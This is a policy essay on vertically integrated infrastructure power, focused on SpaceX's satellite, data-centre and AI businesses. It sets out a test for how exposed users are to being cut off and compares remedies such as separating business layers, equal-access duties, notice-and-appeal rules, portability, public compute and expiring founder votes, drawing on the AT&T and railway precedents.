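1. How many people depend on the service, and how badly would they suffer without it?
2. How long would it take to replace?
3. Can the owner treat one user differently from another?
4. Can users appeal to someone who is able to reverse the owner's decision in time?

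Marciniak's similar test for human rights includes a question about opaque decisions instead of one about discrimination. Opacity is also relevant to the fourth question, as the October 2026 dispute over Ukraine's Starlink service showed. Size is not wrong in itself under either test.

The second and fourth questions are about time, so they can be combined into a rough calculation:

**exposed time = time until replacement or successful appeal, whichever comes first − time the user can cope**

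Any notice the owner has to give counts towards the time the user can cope. If the answer is zero or less, cutting the user off would annoy them but do little harm. The examples below use invented but plausible times.

If a remote clinic loses its Starlink service, it can manage for a week with paper records and a telephone. Buying and installing a terminal from another satellite operator would take eight weeks, a complaint to the national regulator would take six months, and a cable would take two years. The clinic is therefore exposed for seven weeks, from the end of the first week until the new terminal is installed. If no other operator has a licence in that country, the clinic has to wait for the regulator and is exposed for 25 weeks. If SpaceX also has no local business for the regulator to act against, the clinic is exposed until the cable arrives.

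SpaceX can also switch off that one terminal without affecting anyone else. Few people may be affected, but they could lose medical care, and the same is true in thousands of other places. In a city with three fibre providers, the same service would be exposed for a day or two at most.

Suppose a developer rents half its data-centre machines from a competitor, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and equivalent capacity would take nine months to find. If the competitor cancelled, the developer would be without those machines for about six months. An appeal would not help, because the contract allows the competitor to cancel.

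Josh You of Epoch found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that plans to quadruple its compute in a year but adds none for six months will then have half of what it planned.

Even so, the developer's customers are much less exposed than the developer, because most could move to another model within days. The lease is therefore mainly a problem for competition law. It would become a wider governance problem if hospitals or government agencies had built essential work on that developer's model, or if so few landlords remained that they could decide who gets to build frontier models by refusing one developer after another.

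Hundreds of millions of people may use a popular chatbot, but each can replace it in minutes, so the exposed time is zero. By this measure, a chatbot with a huge market share would be less worrying than a satellite network with a few thousand rural customers.

This is partly right, but the calculation covers only the power to cut people off. A chatbot's owner can also steer its answers, and a user who doesn't notice has no reason to leave. The owner can give different users different answers, and users usually have nobody outside the company to complain to. So the last two questions matter most for a chatbot, and the useful evidence comes from regularly testing its answers, not from its market share.

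| | Starlink in a remote area | Leased data centre | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who depends on it | Few people, sometimes for urgent needs | One developer, and its customers indirectly | Very many people, mostly lightly |
| Time to replace | Weeks to years | Months | Minutes |
| Can the owner discriminate? | Yes, by terminal | Yes, by tenant | Yes, by user, and often invisibly |
| Can users appeal? | Depends on the country | Only if the owner breaks the contract | Rarely |
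| Main concern | Being cut off | Rivals losing compute | Hidden steering |

The test has drawbacks that a numerical threshold, such as 45 million users, does not. Companies would find it harder to predict whether a rule applied to them, and two officials could reach different answers about the same clinic. The owner also holds much of the evidence. Customers can misjudge how long switching would take until they try it, so a practice switch provides better evidence than a questionnaire.

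The test could also flag too many cases. A village's only plumber is hard to replace and can refuse whom he likes. The first question should screen out such cases, but someone still has to decide how much harm is enough. A sensible compromise would be to use simple numbers to choose which companies to examine, and the four questions to decide whether there is a problem. The DMA already allows something like this, since the Commission can investigate companies below the DMA's thresholds.

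Deciding when to act is harder. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may leave a position too entrenched to change. Tracking how long it would take to replace a supplier helps somewhat, because that time lengthens before anyone abuses the dependence. If an agency could have changed its AI supplier in one month in 2025 but would need six months in 2027, it has become more dependent, even if the supplier's market share has fallen.

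Officials also need to test an integrated company as a whole. An official who looked only at a remote school's use of Grok would find that the school could replace it in an afternoon. Another who looked only at the school's internet connection would find that it depends on Starlink, but might see no sign of mistreatment. They would have to combine their findings to see that the school may be reluctant to drop Grok because the same company supplies its only connection.

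## Ways to limit integrated power

A government could help a school that gets both its internet connection and its AI from SpaceX by making SpaceX sell one of the two businesses, by forbidding it to tie them together, or by paying for a second connection. Very few governments could force a sale, but any government with enough money could pay for the connection.

| Remedy | Power it would weaken | Who could impose it | Main cost |
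|---|---|---|---|
| Separating layers | Using one layer to gain something in another | Legislatures, or courts in monopoly cases | Lost savings from integration |
| Duty to serve rivals equally | Refusing or overcharging competitors | Legislatures, competition authorities, licensing agencies | Constant disputes over what counts as equal |
| Notice and appeal | Sudden disconnection | Legislatures, telecoms regulators, large customers in their contracts | Slower action against criminals |
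| Portability | Keeping customers who would like to leave | Legislatures, large customers | Engineering work |
| Public compute | Choosing who can afford to build models | Governments with large budgets | Public spending |
| Second suppliers | Leverage over a government | Any agency that buys services | Higher prices |
| Expiry of special votes | One person's control of every layer | Legislatures, stock exchanges, investors before a listing | Less protection for long projects |

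### Why merger review may not have covered SpaceX and xAI

Companies planning a large merger in the United States normally have to notify the competition authorities and wait for them to decide whether to investigate. In 2026 this applied to deals above $133.9 million, with some exceptions for smaller companies. SpaceX's merger with xAI created a company valued at $1.25 trillion but may not have required a filing.

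Patel (2026), in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line*, explains that the exemption for companies under common control lets them move a subsidiary from one division to another without filing each time. The rules trace each company to whoever ultimately controls it, usually through half the votes or the right to choose half the directors.

Neither SpaceX nor xAI has said whether it filed. But records of other deals suggest that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats Musk himself, rather than his companies, as the party to a deal. Analytics Insight's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that the records named him as the seller when Tesla exchanged its stake in xAI for SpaceX shares in March 2026. PYMNTS reports that they later named him as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies. If he also controlled xAI, as SpaceX's prospectus indicates,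 the exemption probably applied. In that case, the FTC reviewed Tesla's small stake in SpaceX but not the merger that led to it.

Outside investors had little opportunity to object to the merger of SpaceX and xAI. Both companies were private, so Musk could complete the deal before explaining it to investors. The D&O Diary (2026) notes that a merger between two listed companies under one controller would ordinarily involve an independent committee, outside advisers, a shareholder vote and public disclosure.

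The exemption covers only the filing. American law still forbids any merger that may substantially lessen competition, and the authorities can challenge one after it closes. They would have had a weak case in February 2026, because SpaceX and xAI sold different things and neither was an important supplier to the other's competitors. Patel expects the case to strengthen if SpaceX builds data centres in orbit that rival developers need, but by then the merger may be impractical to undo.

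A full review might not have changed the outcome. Cursor had different owners, so SpaceX's purchase of it had to go through regulators, as SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reports, and it went ahead. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes American merger policy as permissive, citing among other examples Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of the security company CyberArk, which the authorities did not challenge despite the potential for bundling.

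Lawmakers could narrow the exemption by requiring a filing when two companies under one controller have different outside shareholders and operate in successive layers. Routine reorganisations would stay exempt. But the requirement would not cover a company that builds its next layer instead of buying it. Musk founded xAI and Google developed its own chips, and neither step involved a merger to review.

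### The AT&T break-up

The best-known separation of layers in communications, the breakup of AT&T, took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T had owned most of America's local telephone networks and the dominant long-distance network. Competitors such as MCI could build their own long-distance lines, but they needed AT&T's local wires to reach customers, and AT&T gave them inferior connections. For example, MCI's customers had to dial a local number and an access code before dialling the number they wanted.

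The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company settled in 1982. It gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies, and kept long distance, equipment manufacturing and most of its research arm, Bell Labs. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not sell most long-distance service, so they had little long-distance business of their own to favour.

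After the break-up of the Bell System, AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s, and prices per minute fell by more than half. Prices fell partly because regulators cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones and moved part of the cost onto customers' monthly bills. *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patents rose by about 19%, driven by companies outside the old Bell System.

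Other results were less impressive. Local service remained nearly a monopoly for years, and AT&T's successors patented less. A judge had to supervise the settlement, and the regional companies often waited years for permission to enter a new business. Congress lifted the ban on long distance in 1996, subject to conditions, and the companies then began to merge. By the end of 2006 only three were left, one of which had bought what remained of AT&T and taken its name.

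### The railways that owned coal mines

Congress first tried to control the railways by making them treat customers equally. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" prices, banned undue favouritism and forced railways to publish their rates. These are the main duties of a common carrier, a transport or communications business that must serve everyone on fair terms.

Equal freight rates did not protect independent coal mines from railways that owned mines themselves. Suppose coal costs $2 a ton to dig and sells for $3.80, and the railway charges every mine $2 a ton for transport that costs the railway 50 cents. An independent mine loses 20 cents on each ton. The railway's own mine also loses 20 cents on paper, but the railway makes $1.50 on the transport, so the company as a whole earns $1.30 a ton and can keep charging that rate until the independents go out of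 business.

In 1906 Congress therefore tried to separate railways from the businesses that produced the goods they carried. A clause in the Hepburn Act banned railways from carrying most goods that they had produced or owned, with an exception for timber. The Supreme Court weakened the clause in 1909 by ruling that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it held shares, so railways could keep their mines by putting them in separate companies.

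The government had to bring further cases to close this gap. In 1915 the Court struck down an arrangement in which a railway sold its coal to a company owned by the railway's shareholders. In 1920, 14 years after the Act, the Court ordered the break-up of the Reading group, one of the largest combinations of railways and mines.

### Separating layers in AI

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a similar rule for cloud computing. Companies that rent out basic computing services could not own AI models or applications that depend on those services, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have to part with their cloud businesses. Shareholders would not necessarily lose money, because some investors believe the parts would be worth more separately.

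The proposal exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, such as Meta. This gives SpaceX an incentive to end its leases with Anthropic and Google, because it could then avoid the rule. A law intended to protect developers that rent data centres could therefore cause two of them to lose access to the machines they lease.

Founder control also complicates a break-up. AT&T's shares were so widely spread that no single shareholder controlled the new companies after it was broken up. If SpaceX gave its shareholders matching shares in a separate AI company, Musk would have most of the votes in both. A separation law would have to stop one person from controlling both companies, or it would have the same weakness as the railway clause of 1906.

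AI also changes much faster than the telephone network did. Ten years passed between the lawsuit against AT&T and the break-up, while a leading AI model stays at the frontier for a few months. AT&T had a monopoly on the wires into most American homes, but no company controls computing power to that degree. Starlink's position is closer to AT&T's in places that no cable or mobile network reaches.

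SpaceX could be divided in three main places:

- **Between rockets and satellites.** This would help satellite operators that buy launches from a competitor. It would also be the most expensive cut, because Starlink depends on cheap launches and most of SpaceX's flights are for its own use.
- **Between data centres and models.** This would remove SpaceX's reason to favour Grok over its tenants. But most of its computing power is already useful to outsiders, and the tenants have other suppliers.
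- **Between Starlink and the AI business.** This would stop SpaceX from using a remote school's connection to sell it Grok. It would cost little in lost efficiency today because the two businesses barely supply each other, though the AI business would lose the support of Starlink's profits when it borrowed.

The third cut looks the most attractive, but it will become much harder if SpaceX puts data centres on satellites and connects them through Starlink. American courts are unlikely to order it before that happens. In September 2025 a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

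### Duties to serve rivals

A duty to serve rivals limits how an integrated company can treat them but does not break the company up. In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf, a coding tool company, that Windsurf would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also said it had limited capacity and was giving priority to lasting partnerships. The OpenAI deal later fell through, but some users had already left Windsurf.

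*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes that a developer selling outside companies access to its models be barred from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. The developer could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers involved in crime, fraud or security threats. Congress could impose the rule, or the FTC could try to do so under its existing powers, though companies would probably sue. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer legislation. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) repeated the call in May.

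Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) says existing American law is unlikely to stop a model owner from disadvantaging customers it competes with, because courts rarely require companies to do business with their rivals.

A duty of this kind on model developers would have restricted Anthropic in the Windsurf case, while a similar duty on data-centre owners would protect it as SpaceX's tenant.

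Shortages would be the hardest cases to judge. If customers want 150 machines and only 100 exist, a regulator could give everyone two-thirds of what they ask for, but then everyone would ask for more. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the owner's model as a customer. And as the coal example shows, an integrated owner may not care what price it charges itself, so the regulator would need to examine its costs as well as its prices. A company that expects to share its next data centre on terms a regulator sets may build a smaller one.

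European authorities have shown that they can act quickly when a company restricts rivals' access to its platform. In October 2025, Meta announced new WhatsApp business terms that would exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while its own assistant stayed in the app. About two months later, in December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case that month.

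### Conditions on satellite licences

Regulators that already license a satellite company can impose access duties on it without a new law. So far, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has mostly used this power for other purposes. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC's November 2026 order on SpaceX's orbital data centres approved part of the application and deferred the rest. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists conditions including limits on radio spectrum, protection against interference, and deployment deadlines. None of these would require SpaceX to rent orbital computing power to competitors.

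Amazon's satellite business, Amazon Leo (2026), petitioned the FCC to consider competition when reviewing SpaceX's plan to launch a million satellites. It argued that the plan would make SpaceX the "gatekeeper to space", because SpaceX wanted to use altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometres and later operators would have to plan their launches and orbits around its satellites. The petition also argued that SpaceX was reserving orbits it could not fill, since launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years at the 2025 worldwide rate of 4,526 a year.

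Amazon has an obvious interest in delaying a competitor, and SpaceX's reply (2026) called Amazon and Viasat "would-be SpaceX competitors". But hoarding is a recognised problem, which is why the FCC sets deadlines. In January, SpaceX argued for strict enforcement of deadlines against speculative applications, then asked the FCC to waive them for its own million satellites. The FCC imposed deadlines, but gave SpaceX 12 years to launch half of the constellation, compared with the six years allowed by Amazon's 2020 licence.

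The FCC has used deadlines more directly to protect competition in Amazon's case. When Amazon fell behind on launching its satellites, the agency extended its deadline over SpaceX's objections, saying that it wanted Americans to have several satellite providers. The Next Web's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* reports that Amazon lost its priority for shared spectrum until March 2028, unless it catches up sooner.

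Other countries can use their own licences to require operators to keep a local office with assets, give notice before cutting off service and treat AI services equally. The European Commission's proposed Space Act, published in June 2025, would apply safety and security rules to foreign satellite operators that serve the EU. The US State Department has objected that it appears to target American companies. A small country that made similar demands could face the same pressure and be less able to resist, or SpaceX could decline to serve it.

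### Notice, appeal and portability

A notice period gives users time to find an alternative. The remote clinic in the earlier example needed eight weeks to replace its Starlink terminal. If SpaceX had to give 60 days' notice, the clinic could have the new terminal running before the old one stopped. Under the same rule, an AI developer that needed nine months to replace its machines would still be without them for about seven months, so the notice period has to depend on how long the service takes to replace.

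A 2019 EU regulation is one precedent for such a rule. It required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending their service, with exceptions such as repeated violations. A network rule would need exceptions too. For example, SpaceX should not have to give scam compounds in Myanmar two months' warning. It could disconnect them at once and justify the decision to an independent reviewer within days.

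Notice is of little use to soldiers who need a connection during an attack. Governments that pay SpaceX for military communications could instead use the contract to name the officials who may order a restriction, require SpaceX to record every change, and give the customer immediate access to those records. Such records might have settled who limited Ukraine's service in October 2026, but they would not have stopped the White House from giving an order, if that is what happened.

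Portability makes switching providers faster. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to move their data and applications to another provider, with no more than two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition. From January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. These rules help a company whose software runs on ordinary cloud machines much more than a frontier developer that needs 200,000 accelerators, which may not find enough spare capacity elsewhere. Starlink's customers would need new equipment to switch, because its terminals don't work with other companies' satellites.

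### Public compute and second suppliers

Governments can also build or rent computing power and share it with researchers and small companies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) argues for public AI infrastructure on the grounds that public oversight weakens when a few companies control the models and everything they run on. The United States began piloting a shared national research resource in 2024, and Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025.

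The EU has the most ambitious plan for public compute. It would build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, less than half as many as in Colossus. A €20 billion fund would help pay for them. The fund equals about 3% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Public compute on this scale can support university research, independent tests of commercial models and the training of some specialised models. It can't replace a large commercial supplier, and it would still depend on Nvidia. Politicians would also have some say over who gets to use the machines.

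Buying from a second supplier is often more practical, and the US Space Force's launch contracts show roughly what it costs. In April 2025, the Space Force expected to pay SpaceX $5.9 billion for 28 missions, United Launch Alliance $5.4 billion for 19 and Blue Origin $2.4 billion for seven. The average mission costs about $210 million from SpaceX, $280 million from United Launch Alliance and $340 million from Blue Origin. If SpaceX flew all 54 at its average price, the government would save about $2.3 billion, or one-sixth of the total. Some missions are harder than others, so this is a rough estimate of what the government pays to keep three suppliers.

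The same military has become more dependent on SpaceX for communications. In May 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX a $2.29 billion contract to build the backbone of a military data network, according to *American military space closed around one company in seven days* (David, 2026). *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (Akin, 2026) reports that an official has since said the service intends to keep competition for further sensor satellites, ground systems and communications.

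In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against depending on one AI supplier, for instance by securing rights to move their data and models. An agency also has to check whose infrastructure its backup supplier uses. If it uses Grok and keeps Claude as a backup, both could be running in SpaceX's data centres. Similarly, a satellite operator that needs SpaceX's rockets to replace its satellites is a useful backup for only a few years.

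### When special votes expire

An expiry date would turn a founder's special shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period. Groupon's founders accepted such a date when the discount site listed in 2011, and their shares, which had 150 votes each, became ordinary shares five years later. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the main American exchanges to require expiry within seven years unless shareholders voted for an extension, but the exchanges did not adopt the rule.

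A stock exchange has little reason to put a time limit on founders' extra voting rights if other exchanges don't, because founders can list elsewhere. London set a five-year limit when it first allowed dual-class companies into its top market segment in 2021, then dropped the limit for founders in 2024 to attract more listings. The Securities and Exchange Commission may not be able to impose a limit either. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down its rule against taking votes away from existing shareholders, finding that the agency had no authority to regulate how companies divide votes. Congress could give it that authority.

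A seven-year time limit on SpaceX's special shares would run out in June 2033. It would also have to cover Class B shareholders' special right to elect most of the directors. Even then, Musk could usually win votes if his holdings stayed the same.

### What these limits cost

Limits on integration are sure to have some drawbacks. Separation gives up the savings from integration, and second suppliers usually charge more. Review also takes time. ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from a technology trade group, reports that merger investigations took 12.3 months in 2025, up from an average of 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. By comparison, SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus online in about four months. Delaying a data centre by a year during a shortage would harm the developers waiting to rent it.

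Companies also warn that strict rules will weaken America's or Europe's national champions while China supports its own. Scale does matter for data centres and satellite networks, and AT&T's monopoly profits helped pay for the research at Bell Labs. But *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) points out that AT&T also held back inventions that threatened its business, including the answering machine. A 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free and kept it out of other industries. Economists later found that inventions building on those patents increased by 15% outside telecommunications. AT&T lost some of its advantage, but other American companies used its work to build the semiconductor industry.

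The most serious drawback of these remedies is that they can give a government more power over AI companies. An agency that decides which businesses SpaceX must sell, or which customers deserve equal treatment, can be lenient with a company that helps the president and punish one that doesn't. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic gives a practical reason to worry about this.

Some remedies depend less than others on a government's good behaviour. Separation, portability, public compute and second suppliers spread power among more organisations. Once in place, they need little supervision, and a future government would have to persuade several owners to help it abuse its power. But separate owners can each mistreat their own customers, and a village with only one satellite provider gains little if that provider stops selling AI.

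Equal-access duties and rights to notice and appeal make the existing owner answerable for its decisions. They can protect a village that depends on one network from being cut off, without anyone having to build a second. But they need a regulator or court that is independent, well informed and fast, and they fail if the government itself ordered the cut-off. When special voting rights expire, one person loses control of the company, but the company becomes answerable only to its shareholders.

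The better choice therefore depends on who might abuse the power. If Americans mainly fear an erratic owner, a duty to give notice, with a quick appeal, is less drastic than breaking up the company. If they also fear the government, they need several independent suppliers and rules with simple triggers that leave officials little discretion. A small country can't break up SpaceX and may not be able to enforce a judgment against it, but it could buy a few hundred terminals from another operator for its hospitals and test them every month.
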